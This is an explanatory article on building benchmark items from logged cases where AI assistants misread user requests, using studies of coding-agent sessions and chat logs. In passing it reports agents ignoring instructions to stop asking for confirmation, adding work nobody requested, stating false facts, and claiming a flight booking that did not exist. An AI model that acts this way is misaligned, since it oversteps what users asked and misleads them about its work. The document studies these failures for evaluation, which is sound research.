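# Turning logged cases of assistants misreading requests into benchmark items

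## What counts as a logged misreading, and what a test item needs

People tend to ask AI assistants for things in few words, so the assistant has to work out what they mean before it can act, and sometimes it gets this wrong. If the service logs the conversation, a researcher can turn the mistake into a test by giving a model the same request in the same circumstances and checking how the model interprets it. Such a test is one kind of evaluation, or "eval", which means giving an AI system an input and applying a rule to the output to measure success. A benchmark is a set of such tests given to many models.

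In one real case, a developer was using a coding agent, an assistant that can edit files and run commands, to work on a website with a page of trending memes. At turn 77 of the session, the developer typed "could we paginate?" The agent said yes, proposed changing the interface that supplies the page with memes and making the page scrollable, and built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the visitor scrolls down. The developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The agent replied that the page already had infinite scroll pagination, so there was no need to navigate by hand.

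In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this exchange, from a set of 20,574 logged sessions, as their representative example of misread intent. They wrote that the result did not match the "likely expectation" of explicit page controls, and that the agent chose a different design than the developer "appeared to want". Their caution is warranted, because the developer never wrote "I meant numbered pages". A message like that, which corrects the assistant's understanding, is a repair, and the question at turn 79 is at best a weak one. Who should decide what the developer meant is a separate dispute.

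### A misreading and four other failures

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, draws on nine fields of research and defines a misunderstanding as a gap between the meaning a speaker intended and the meaning the listener reconstructs, when that gap is large enough to affect what people do next. Tang and colleagues use a narrower, more practical category, in which the agent acts on a wrong interpretation of the request. Combining the two, a test-builder can define a misreading as a wrong interpretation of what the user asked, as distinct from a failure to carry out a request the assistant understood. An incident is a stretch of a real log in which an assistant acted on a reading that the user appears not to have meant.

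An assistant can misread the content of a request, as with "paginate", which can mean either page links or endless scrolling. It can also misread the type of request. In another of Tang and colleagues' cases, a developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent took the question for a complaint and changed the slides' aspect ratio, and the developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in 16:9 landscape. In the standard account of this second error from philosophy of language, which Abbaschian reviews, the listener hears the words correctly but mistakes what the speaker is doing with them. The pagination request carries some of the same risk, because "could we paginate?" is literally a question about whether something is possible. The agent treated it as an instruction, and the developer did not object to that part.

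Misreadings account for roughly 27% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues catalogued, and four of their other categories are easy to confuse with misreadings.

- An agent can break an instruction it had no trouble understanding. Some developers told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and it went on asking after repeated complaints.
- Extra work is a different fault: the developer sets a narrow task and the agent adds infrastructure that nobody requested.
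- Faulty code can follow from a correct reading. One developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent wrote a test that expected the year 1961 where the existing function returned 1936.
- An agent can also state a false fact. One told a developer that the files named in a build error did not exist in the project, and the next build failed with errors in the same files.

A rough way to separate these is to imagine stopping the agent just before it acts and making it restate the request. In the test-writing case, the agent would have restated it correctly ("you want more thorough tests") and gone wrong later, whereas in the pagination case the restatement itself would have been wrong. The categories do overlap. About 30% of Tang and colleagues' episodes carry more than one label, and 39% of the episodes of extra work, including the slide case, also count as misread intent. A test-builder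 still has to separate them, because an item that a model can fail through a bug in its code measures coding as well as reading, and the score won't show which one caused the failure.

### From log to item

A log here is a stored record of user turns, assistant turns and tool calls, which are the file edits and commands that the assistant issued. Tang and colleagues drew their logs from SpecStory and Entire.io. SpecStory exports chat histories as timestamped text files, which some developers then commit to public code repositories, and Entire.io records sessions with command-line agents. Neither source shows whether the developer silently undid the agent's work or edited the code by hand, and neither preserves the state of the project at each moment. SpecStory exports also do not record which model was answering.

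An item is one benchmark task. It has an input that the model sees, an environment (any files and tools the model can use), and a rule for scoring the answer. For misreadings, the rule depends on the reference reading, which is the interpretation, or set of interpretations, treated as correct. Ordinary coding tests can usually leave this unstated.

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a task in much the same way, as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. It also distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Checking the outcome catches this kind of failure but would not, on its own, catch a misreading. The memes page did have what the agent claimed to have built, so the transcript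 and outcome agreed, but they didn't match what the developer had meant.

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how far a raw incident is from a finished item. It describes a pipeline at Meta that turns the company's own coding sessions into tests without manual labelling. The pipeline takes conversations in which a developer typed one prompt, accepted the resulting code and merged it. It undoes that code change in the current codebase, searches for tests that the change affects, and keeps a test only if it fails while the change is absent. Every finished item has the developer's exact prompt, a hidden code change known to have satisfied the developer, and at least one test that distinguishes success from failure. The pipeline reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks.

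The pagination incident has less to offer on every count.

The log preserves the developer's exact words, so the item has an input. But the request came at turn 77, so someone has to choose the cut point (where the input ends, normally just before the mistaken response) and decide how much of the earlier conversation to keep. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by admitting only single-turn conversations.

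A model taking the test needs the original environment, the memes site as it stood at turn 77, but a chat log contains only the parts of the site that came up in the conversation. Meta could start from its current codebase and remove a known change, but here the test builder first has to find the starting point.

The largest gap is the reference reading. In Meta's items, the developer's acceptance determines what counts as a good response. A logged misreading includes a response the user did not want, and often nothing else. Tang and colleagues mark the resolution of the infinite-scroll incident as unknown. The log is decent evidence that infinite scroll disappointed the developer, but much weaker evidence of what would have satisfied them, which might have been numbered links, a "next" button, or perhaps only an explanation.

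The log contains no scoring rule, and Meta's method would not easily supply one. Page links and infinite scroll both need the site to deliver memes in batches, so a test of the batching would probably pass with either one. The two differ in what the visitor sees, and Jha and colleagues' filter discards requests that concern only the user interface, because tests cannot judge them reliably.

There is a reason for the mismatch. Jha and colleagues drop any change that took more than one conversation, partly to make sure that the request was not underspecified, meaning that it left open a choice on which the right response depends. Tang and colleagues found just such a gap in the request behind 44% of their misreadings. A pipeline that selects for requests that went well will throw most of these incidents away. (Even its filter misread some prompts. Given requests such as "Can you add some logs",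 the model that sorted them filed five under investigation, when the developers wanted a code change.)

### Why real incidents

Writing ambiguous requests from scratch would fill the hardest gap in the logged cases, because the writer would know the intended meaning. But an invented prompt contains only the ambiguity its author thought of, and the ambiguities authors imagine are a poor sample of the ones users produce.

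Husain (2026) reports in *Case Study* that Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit with a lesson-planning assistant, wrote its quality criteria before looking at what was going wrong. Most of those criteria never turned up as failures, but the team had already spent time labelling data for them. This is one team and one product, but the problem applies more widely because people who design a test without first looking at real failures write down the ones they expect.

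Larger-scale evidence also shows that test prompts differ from real ones. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests that developers typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks taken from GitHub issue reports. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. When Kim and colleagues cut 381 benchmark tasks down to match the realistic pattern and ran seven models on them, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The drop came mainly from missing information, while a casual tone on its own made little difference. The most important omission was, for bug fixes, a statement of the behaviour the user wanted, which made a difference of about 8 percentage points.

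This does not show that the models misread 6.4% more requests. A model can fail a bare request because it lacks a fact or because it guessed wrong about the aim, and a solve rate does not separate the two. Kim and colleagues also had a language model rewrite existing issues, so their items only imitate the form of real requests. Their criticism of earlier work still applies here. They object that other benchmark builders shortened problem statements or added ambiguity by rule of thumb, without data on how users actually leave things out.

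Kim and colleagues and the Meta team studied only the beginnings of conversations, but the pagination request came late. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), a study of 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools, found that a third of sessions had three or more user messages, and that messages shrank from about 31 words at the start to between 16 and 19 later. By that point users are relying on earlier messages. The three-word pagination request at turn 77 is an extreme case of this common habit, and few test writers would have the patience to invent the 76 turns before it.

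Test items can be built from logs at scale, at least for chat. *UXBench* (2026) has 7,400 test cases drawn from more than 70,000 real conversations with a Chinese assistant.

### What the laboratories advise, and for which kind of test

Companies that build assistants recommend making tests from failures. Anthropic tells teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to turn user reports from the bug tracker and support queue into test cases. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* advises developers to log everything so that they can mine the logs for cases later, and warns against test sets that do not resemble production traffic. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) also recommends sampling the logs on a schedule, sending ambiguous or costly cases to an expert, and adding the expert's judgement to the test set.

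Anthropic's guidance says that two specialists working independently should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a task. Each task should have a reference solution, a known answer that passes, to prove that passing is possible. Everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. If a task tells an agent to write a script without saying where to save it, and the test looks in one particular folder, the agent can write a correct script and still fail. Anthropic also recommends including both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because testing only one kind produces a one-sided system.

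This advice is sound for most tests, but it creates a problem for misreadings because the obvious way to follow it is to clean up the request. If "could we paginate?" becomes "add numbered page links at the bottom", the specialists will agree on every verdict, but the item will no longer test how a model reads a vague request. The request has to stay vague, so the surrounding context and the scoring rule have to make the verdict clear. The hardest thing to establish about any item of this type is whether they can make it clear enough.

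How much it matters depends on what the test is for. A regression test checks that a fault, once fixed in a product, stays fixed. Anthropic expects such tests to pass nearly 100% of the time and treats any drop as a sign that something has broken. The team at Nova Escola runs a suite every day on 2% of live traffic to catch regressions. A product's owner can also decide what an ambiguous request means. If the company behind the coding agent decides that "paginate" means page links unless the user says otherwise, it can enforce that with a regression test without needing anyone outside to agree.

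A benchmark that compares models has no such authority behind it. NIST, the US standards institute, worked with results from 22 leading models on three shared benchmarks in its report AI 800-3, and no single company's house rule could fairly apply to all 22. A model that builds infinite scroll has made an error only if the developer's intention was recoverable, meaning a competent reader could have inferred it from the context available at the cut point. This stricter requirement comes from comparing models, whether or not the test set is private. Meta's test set contains proprietary code and will stay inside the company, yet Jha and colleagues used it to compare five models.

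For a benchmark, then, the conversion runs as follows:

1. Find a candidate incident in the logs and confirm that the assistant misread the request.
2. Choose the cut point and restore the earlier turns, files and tools that the item needs.
3. Decide on the reference reading, and on whose word to accept it.
4. Check whether independent readers reach that reading from the same context.
5. Write the scoring rule and run models on the item.
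6. Interpret the scores, bearing in mind that every item began as some assistant's failure.

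## Finding misreadings in logs and checking that they are real

Showing that an assistant misread a request requires evidence of both what the assistant took the request to mean and what the user meant. The log usually has good evidence of the assistant's reading, because the assistant acted on it. Evidence of what the user meant has to come from how the user reacted, so a researcher searches the log for reactions and then checks whether each one points to a misreading.

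### How a misreading comes to light

The most useful kind of reaction follows a pattern that Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls third-position repair. The misunderstood words are in first position, the reply that reveals the misunderstanding is in second, and the correction is in third. People seldom say how they have understood each other, but their replies show it. In Schegloff's example, someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows that they heard a question, thought the speaker had finished, and took the question to need only a short reply. The first speaker can compare this with what they meant and correct any misunderstanding in their next turn.

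One of his transcripts comes from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open, and the engineer started pointing out shelters. She explained that she meant the roads, not the shelters. The engineer said "Oh!" and began again with the roads. This is close to ideal evidence for someone building a test, because the officer identified both the reading the engineer acted on and the one she intended.

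Most trouble is resolved before third position, because speakers often clarify their own words before anyone answers, and listeners who are unsure usually ask straight away. Third-position repair deals with the remaining cases, where the listener saw no problem and went ahead. Logged misreadings are among these cases, because an assistant that asks a clarifying question gives the user a chance to explain before it acts.

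*Repairs in a Block World* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, applies the same pattern to a person instructing a machine. It adds a fourth turn, in which the machine tries the original request again. If the user accepts the second attempt, the log contains both a wrong reading and a better one. In the memes session, the fourth turn did not help because the agent defended what it had built.

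Users do not always correct a system as plainly as the press officer did. In the 1990s CSELT, an Italian telecommunications laboratory, built DIALOGOS, a telephone service for railway timetables. Danieli (1996), in *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication*, distinguished two ways it failed. Sometimes the system could not interpret the caller at all, in which case it detected the failure and asked the caller to rephrase. At other times it misinterpreted the caller, often because the speech recogniser had confused two place names, and only the caller could tell. When one caller said "From Milano to Roma", the system asked whether they wanted to go to Arona, and the caller corrected it by repeating "From Milano to Roma."

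Callers very often began a correction this way, Danieli found, without the word "no". They repeated themselves, only louder. Repetition in Italian mostly serves to confirm, with an unstressed intonation, so the same words could mean yes or no depending on how the caller said them. A typed log has lost that information, apart from what survives in capitals and punctuation. (The developer's question about the next page ended in "!?".)

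DIALOGOS handled this by comparing each reply with the replies it expected. When a caller answered a yes-or-no question by restating the destination, it treated the answer as a denial and reinterpreted the earlier turn. In another call, the system interpreted "Pisa" as Pisa airport and said so in its next question, but the caller answered the question and didn't correct the station until two turns later. A search that checks only the message right after the mistaken response will miss such cases.

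### The weaker signals and how often they occur

Explicit corrections are scarce, so researchers working with large logs also look for other signs of trouble. *UXBench*, the Chinese chat benchmark, searched 40,000 sessions for six such signs.

| Signal | How the team found it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Wording very close to the previous request | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | Wording very close to the previous request | 4,773 |
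| Skim | A new message soon after a long reply | 756 |
| Complain | Fixed text patterns for dissatisfaction | 199 |
| Dismiss | Fixed text patterns for dissatisfaction | 187 |
| Dislike | The user pressed the dislike button | 65 |

A language model then checked the cases that the rules had picked out. About 93% of these are repeats and rephrasings, which are the least informative. A user might repeat a request because the assistant misread it, because the answer was poor, or because they want another version of an answer they liked. A dislike clearly shows that the user was dissatisfied, but there was only one for every 159 repeats, and it doesn't show whether the assistant misread the request or understood it and answered badly.

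A reply counts as skimmed if the user's next message arrives within 30 seconds and the delay in seconds is less than 0.15 times the length of the reply. The team set these thresholds using skims that came just before a dislike. If length means characters, as it does in the benchmark's statistics, a 100-character reply allows 15 seconds and anything over 200 characters allows the full 30. Replies in one part of the finished benchmark averaged between 748 and 836 characters, so for a typical reply only the 30-second limit would matter. The rule would then catch users who saw from the first line that the assistant had misunderstood them, but also users who found their answer there.

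In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) classified user messages by their role in mutual understanding. They counted repairs, reformulations (users rewording their own earlier request) and restarts (new sessions that open by repairing or reformulating an instruction from the previous 30 minutes). Across WildChat and Bing Chat, two sets of conversations with AI assistants, 5% of human turns were reformulations and 18% were repairs. In MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person played the assistant, 4% were reformulations and 3% were repairs. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions were restarts.

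The 18% figure counts repairs, and not every repair follows a misreading. One of Shaikh and colleagues' examples is "Just give me the story, nothing else", from a user whose assistant had supplied the story along with a lot of extra material. The figure may also vary a good deal between datasets. Shaikh and colleagues write that restarts, at 10.7%, are more common than repairs, which is hard to reconcile with 18% unless the repair rate in WildChat was well below the average.

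Abbaschian, citing a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, reports that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. The contrast between 18% and 3% seems to conflict with this, but both findings could hold if people leave a larger share of misunderstandings unrepaired with machines and also run into far more of them. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make direct comparisons difficult, so the contrast is only a rough one.

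They also found that signs of a breakdown cluster within conversations. In WildChat, a user's first turn had a 12% chance of showing such signs, and a turn that followed one with these signs had a 30% chance. A researcher who finds one flagged message should therefore read the messages around it and count repeated complaints about the same misreading as one case.

Developers push back on coding agents even more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions recorded through Entire.io, with data up to September 2026. (Tang and colleagues used an earlier, smaller release of the same dataset.) Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and sent a correction, a rejection or a report of failure in another 45.7%, about half of all turns in total. Yet a judge model, meaning a language model that labels logs or grades answers in place of a person,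 gave 87.5% of the sessions a success rating of 50 or more out of 100. If most sessions go well despite this much pushback, then much of it must be the ordinary way people steer an agent. For example, an agent may have understood the request perfectly even when the developer reports that a test is still failing.

### How reliably people and software detect the signals

People can agree on whether a user is reacting to the assistant's last answer, but they agree less on the kind of reaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, and two of them independently labelled about 54 of those conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback and 0.74 on whether the feedback was positive,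 negative or absent. It fell to 0.60 on the finer distinctions that a search for misreadings needs, such as whether the user was rephrasing, pointing out an error or supplying a correction.

They then gave the same job to GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples in its prompt. On the fully labelled conversations, about four in ten of the turns it flagged were not feedback (61.1% precision), and it missed nearly two thirds of the actual feedback (35.9% recall). On an older, sparser set of labels, the same detector scored 100% precision and 69.2% recall. Each example in that set was a short extract ending in a turn already known to be feedback, so there was little for the detector to flag wrongly. Testing any detector only on cases already found is likely to make it look better than it is in the same way.

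GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, well behind current ones. Shaikh and colleagues also used it, and reported an average F1 score of 0.75 (a combination of precision and recall) against human labels on a small sample of dialogues.

Newer models also struggle with this kind of judgement. *UXBench* includes a task in which a model reads a conversation up to the assistant's reply and predicts whether the user reacted well or badly. The best of 26 models without special training, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the good replies but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and every model tested was better at recognising good replies. A model that the *UXBench* team trained on user feedback recognised 72.4% of the bad replies. This task is harder than Liu and colleagues' because the model does not see the user's next message, so the scores cannot replace theirs. They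 do suggest that a model will miss many failures if it judges a reply without seeing the user's reaction.

Detecting feedback more accurately would still not be enough to detect misreadings. In Liu and colleagues' WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 user turns from the fifth onward counted as feedback. Their definition is broad enough to include "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which may only mean that the user noticed something missing. Feedback can show where to look, but a person or program then has to read the exchange and decide what went wrong.

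### From 29,896 records to 16,118

Tang and colleagues built the most thorough such procedure for coding sessions, using GPT-5.4 for every automated stage. They first converted each log into a sequence of turns, keeping the developer's messages in full and shortening the agent's to 5,000 characters each in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. They then gave the model each session as a whole, because a complaint at turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction at turn 3.

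For each breakdown, the model wrote a record with a description, quotations with their turn numbers, and a confidence rating. It also noted whether the agent had failed to do what the developer asked or had misunderstood what the developer meant. Tang and colleagues prompted the model to prefer a few well-supported cases to many doubtful ones, and not to infer dissatisfaction that the developer had not expressed. They discarded the low-confidence records, which left 29,896.

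When they read 100 of these by hand, they found recurring false alarms despite the instructions. They added a second pass, in which the model received only a record's description and quotations and judged whether the quotations supported the claim. This pass kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%. It rejected the others for the following reasons.

| Problem with the record | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
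| The agent may have done the work outside the visible chat | 35.7% |
| It claims the agent missed the developer's intention, but the developer never corrected the agent | 19.6% |
| It objects to an unrequested action, but the developer did not | 15.0% |
| The session ended before the agent could finish | 13.0% |
| It depends on facts about the project that the quotations do not show | 8.7% |
| It objects to the agent's manner, but the developer did not | 4.3% |
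| The quotations contradict the description | 3.5% |
| It mistakes a gap left by shortening the log for the agent's behaviour | 0.4% |

The largest group of rejected records, roughly 4,900 of 13,778, arises because chat logs can omit an agent's actions. An agent writes that it will update a file, the chat shows no update, and the model classifies the agent as having done nothing. Many coding tools display file edits and commands outside the chat, so their absence from it is weak evidence that the agent didn't act.

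Complaints that the developer never made account for another 39%, spread over three rows of the table. In these cases the model judged the agent by its own standards, for example that it should have asked before acting, although the developer showed no sign of minding. This error is the more dangerous one for a benchmark of misreadings, because a judge model that would have read a request differently can record its own preference as the user's intention. The resulting item would then reward other models for agreeing with the judge.

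Telling the model exactly which mistakes to avoid prevented many false alarms. When Tang and colleagues removed the definitions of the eight problems and left only the general criterion, the share of records that passed rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the newly accepted records, and 27 were false alarms.

Two people then checked 200 of the surviving records. Every quotation appeared word for word in the original session, and the reviewers judged 93% of the records to be genuine breakdowns (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). Two annotators also rated how fully the procedure covered 30 sessions, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. This rating can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' recall because it covers whole episodes with visible pushback, a much narrower target than any turn that contains feedback.

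The results did not depend heavily on the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the same three stages on 500 sessions and found 362 valid episodes, while GPT-5.4 found 340. Shortening the agent's turns may matter more than Tang and colleagues think. They reran the first stage on 30 sessions with nothing cut, and the two sets of episodes overlapped by 81.8%. Nearly one in five of the episodes found in either run was therefore missing from the other, though they conclude that shortening rarely adds or removes any. Some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs, but a builder who plans to use an incident from a long session should still check the full log before trusting the record.

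### How many of the breakdowns are misreadings

About 4,340 episodes, or 27% of the valid ones, count as misread intent, which is roughly one for every five sessions. This is a large supply for a benchmark that might need a few hundred items.

The 93% precision covers breakdowns of every kind, so it does not guarantee that an episode in this group is a misreading. When two researchers independently labelled 100 records by type of failure, they chose exactly the same labels for 79% of them. The judge model matched their agreed answers 84% of the time. Multiplying 0.93 by 0.84 gives about 0.78, so a builder might expect about a fifth of the 4,340 episodes to be either not breakdowns or breakdowns of another type. This estimate is rough because the 84% is an average over all types of failure, and accuracy may differ for misreadings. A person should therefore read every episode before it becomes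 an item.

Tang and colleagues trace 44% of misreadings, about 1,915 episodes, to an underspecified request, but this number is less secure. The two researchers gave the same answer about the cause of a breakdown only 65% of the time, and the judge model matched their settled answer 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other on 60%. These percentages don't allow for agreement by chance, so they are a more lenient measure than Cohen's kappa. But the matching rule was strict, because an answer could include up to two causes and counted as a match only if it was identical.

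Tang and colleagues think the question of why a breakdown happened is inherently difficult. An annotator first has to decide what went wrong, and disagreement about that leads to disagreement about the cause. The log also omits much of the information needed to identify the cause. The judge model marked the cause as impossible to determine in 27% of all episodes.

The definitions also contribute. The instructions to the judge describe misread intent as a case where the request left room for interpretation and the agent filled it wrongly. They describe an underspecified request in almost the same terms. Taken literally, these definitions imply that nearly every misreading should also be labelled as involving an underspecified request, yet fewer than half were. The judge apparently distinguished requests whose openness was harmless from those whose openness caused the misreading, but the instructions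 do not explain how to tell them apart. The judge also saw only each record and its quotations, so a request that looks vague in four quoted turns may have been clear to someone who had read the previous seventy.

For these reasons, the 1,915 episodes are best treated as candidates for review. Independent readers who are given the context the agent had can test whether a particular request was ambiguous at the time.

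### Checking the pagination request

Simple searches would probably have missed the pagination incident. "Could we paginate?" and "how do i navigate to the next page!?" have no words in common, so a rule based on similar wording would not flag the second message as a repeat or a rephrasing. That message also contains no obvious complaint words. A person sorting messages by hand might label it a clarifying question or a follow-up, and Shaikh and colleagues report that much of the early disagreement among their annotators was over those two labels. Tang and colleagues' procedure found the incident because the model read the whole session.

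The agent's interpretation of the request is well documented. Its plan at turn 78 to make the page scrollable is a very clear example of Schegloff's second position.

The developer's reply is weaker evidence, because the press officer at the civil defence headquarters named both the wrong reading and the right one, while the developer named neither. Turn 79 does contain the phrase "the next page", which makes sense only if the developer expected separate pages, and its punctuation suggests surprise or annoyance. This counted as a correction in Tang and colleagues' second pass. A stricter reader could call it a request for help and reject the record for lack of pushback.

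The agent may also not have misread the request. If the scrolling was broken and no more memes loaded, a developer who was happy with infinite scroll would see one screenful and ask how to reach the rest. The agent would then have read the request acceptably but written faulty code. The only evidence that the feature worked is the agent's reply at turn 80, which it based on the code without mentioning that it had looked at the page. Tang and colleagues' summary of the episode also lists "further rework on scrolling behavior" among its negative consequences, which is at least as consistent with a developer who wanted working infinite scroll as with one who wanted page links. Another possibility is that the developer decided on page links only after seeing infinite scroll.

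A misreading is the likelier explanation, mainly because of "the next page". But these four turns are not enough to accept the incident, so a builder should label it a "probable misreading" until someone has checked the messages after turn 80, which could settle the question. If the developer went on to ask for buttons or page numbers, that confirms the misreading. If the developer asked the agent to fix the scrolling, the incident belongs with the coding errors.

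### What the logs leave out

Every method so far depends on the user typing something, but many users who get the wrong thing will fix it themselves. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases by design. They point out that developers tend to speak up when an agent breaks a rule or goes beyond the task, but may quietly fix a small bug in the editor. They do not say how often developers stay silent about a misreading. A misreading that takes ten seconds to undo is presumably less likely to produce a complaint than one that takes an afternoon.

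Researchers can find traces of these silent corrections in coding logs by linking the logs to the project's history. Baumann and colleagues linked sessions to the code that developers finally saved. They found that 59.4% of the code the agents produced survived into the saved version and that developers deleted 29.8%. Developers delete code for many reasons besides the agent misreading a request, including bugs, abandoned experiments and changes of plan. A session in which the developer deleted everything without complaining would be worth checking, but it would rarely show what the developer had wanted instead.

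Other users complain and then leave, so the log may not include the explanation a benchmark needs. In a sample of 2,000 complaints to the assistant behind *UXBench*, more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to make amends. Some users start again in a new session, which looks like an unrelated conversation unless the log identifies users. Shaikh and colleagues could count restarts in only one of their three datasets, WildChat, because the other two had no user identifiers. Abandoned sessions may also never reach the log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions amounted to another 30% and each scored zero, the average success rating in their data would fall from 73.2 to 51.2.

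The hardest misreadings to find are those that nobody notices. Abbaschian considers these the most serious kind, since neither party has any reason to correct them. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes how a misreading can look like agreement. In one case, a user said they would return to a software framework later and unify the code, but needed a way out of their current problem that day. The assistant answered "Got it" and offered a plan that ruled out unifying anything later. It appeared to accept the user's decision, but treated the work they had postponed as something to avoid.

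Bensen showed this exchange to models from ten families and asked them to rate the interaction. None identified the reversal without help, and those that mentioned the user's plan to return to the framework approved of dropping it. The evidence is slight, because both of Bensen's main examples come from his own sessions and he alone scored the models' answers. But it suggests that a judge model reading the log may miss the same misreadings that users miss. If so, combining the two would recover few of them.

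## What context the item must keep

A fair item gives the tested model everything relevant that the original assistant could see when it answered, and nothing that appeared only later. If the builder leaves out something the assistant had, the request may become impossible to interpret, and the benchmark will count the builder's omission as the model's error. Including later information may reveal the answer, so that the model can get it right without interpreting the request.

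The item must keep everything the assistant could see, including what it didn't look at. If a coding agent could open any file in a project, the item needs the whole project, because the clue may be in a file the agent never opened. The user often knows things the assistant had no access to, such as how a page looks in the browser. These stay out of the item, even when they would settle what the request meant.

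### What an assistant can see

Each made-up request below depends on a different part of what an assistant may have available.

| What the assistant had | Request | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | "Keep it under 500" | The limit is a price for a travel assistant and a word count for a writing assistant |
| Earlier turns | "Do the same for the other one" | Neither "the same" nor "the other one" refers to anything |
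| Open files and selected text | "Rename this" | "This" could be a variable, a function or the whole file |
| Tool results | "Delete the duplicates" | An earlier search matched records by email address, but the model may match them by name |
| Stored memory or user profile | "Use the usual format" | The model has to guess which format is usual |
| Date and place | "Book a table for 6/7" | The date is 7 June in the United States and 6 July in Britain |
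| Permissions | "Can you send this to Priya?" | An assistant with access to email should send it, and one without can only offer a draft |

Outside researchers usually don't have the system prompt, so they must get it from the company or do without it. Companies also revise these prompts, so the item needs the version from the day of the incident.

Earlier turns matter most when people refer back to them. For *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2025) recorded ten people giving spoken instructions to an experimenter who operated a web browser for them. One participant asked the experimenter to open the first two search results in new tabs, then to "look at the first one we just opened". Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the first search result instead of the first new tab. Someone who saw only the current screen would have no reason to prefer the tab.

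The relevant turn can also belong to an earlier task. Another participant explained step by step how to select the dates for a flight, and later, when booking a hotel, covered the same steps in a single instruction. An item that kept only the hotel task would omit the explanation.

Longer histories do not always raise scores. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4o paired with a model that finds where to click, and the pair completed the most tasks when given the last 10 steps. They did worse with more steps, up to a maximum of 305. This is evidence of how much history those models could use, but it doesn't show how much history was needed to understand the user. Trimming every item to the length at which scores peak would remove part of the difficulty. It is fair to fail a model for losing track of a long conversation that the original assistant also had to follow.

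The best evidence on selected text comes from *EDIT-Bench*. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free code editor extension and collected the edits its users requested. Users highlighted some code and typed a short instruction, such as "fix this" or "optimize the computation by better batching the latter part". The median selection was 138 tokens (word fragments) long, in files that were typically about 4,500 tokens, so the highlight greatly narrows what "this" could refer to.

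Chi and colleagues then tested how much the highlight helped seven models from 2025. Adding it to the prompt raised the success rate of five models by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points and lowered it for the other two by 2.6 and 3.7. Adding the cursor position as well helped two models, made no difference to one and hurt four. Most of these differences are too small to rely on, because the benchmark's 540 problems are 109 originals plus their translations, and 3 points corresponds to about three original problems. The exception is GLM-4.6, which lost almost 12 points when it received the cursor position, possibly because of how the prompt marked the cursor.

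These averages also hide the cases that matter here, because they combine detailed instructions, which don't need the highlight, with requests like "fix this", which depend on it. *EDIT-Bench* also has a fairness problem. Its test-writers used the cursor position to work out what each user wanted, but in the main experiments the models received only the highlight. If the meaning of any request depended on the cursor, the models had to guess something the test-writers knew.

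User profiles seem to help less with understanding a request than one might expect. In *UXBench Pro*, a follow-up to *UXBench*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 requests with profiles of the people who made them. Each profile covers seven characteristics, including age group, region, schooling and how readily the person clicks "dislike". They also tested judge models on 800 pairs of answers for which the logs showed the user's preference. The judge they trained picked the preferred answer 76.9% of the time without the user's profile and 81.9% with it.

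Nearly all of the improvement came from style. Across 19 judges, the profile raised accuracy by an average of 10.7 points when the better answer was the one that suited the user's preferred style, but lowered it by 1.9 points when the better answer was the one that had inferred what the user needed. Profiles were also less useful once a conversation had started. Replies that an assistant wrote with the profile won 50.2% of comparisons when there was no earlier dialogue, and 41.2% when there was.

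A broad profile is therefore little help in working out what someone meant by a particular request, although a specific memory, such as the participant's routine for choosing dates, can make the meaning clear. The builder should include whatever memory the original assistant had. Compiling a new profile from the logs is a mistake, because the assistant never had that profile and it may draw on things the user did after the request.

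Replay means giving the logged input to a model again and collecting a new response. Some services insert the current date automatically, so "this Friday" refers to a later date if the item is replayed in a later week. The builder has to keep the date and time zone constant.

### When the user spoke

Voice assistants add another way to get the input wrong, because the log may contain words that the assistant never received. Many of them convert speech to text and pass only the text to a language model. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested both these systems and ones that process sound directly, using simulated callers in 213 scenarios. They judged a model's reasoning against the transcript if it worked from one, and against what the caller had intended to say if it processed the sound directly.

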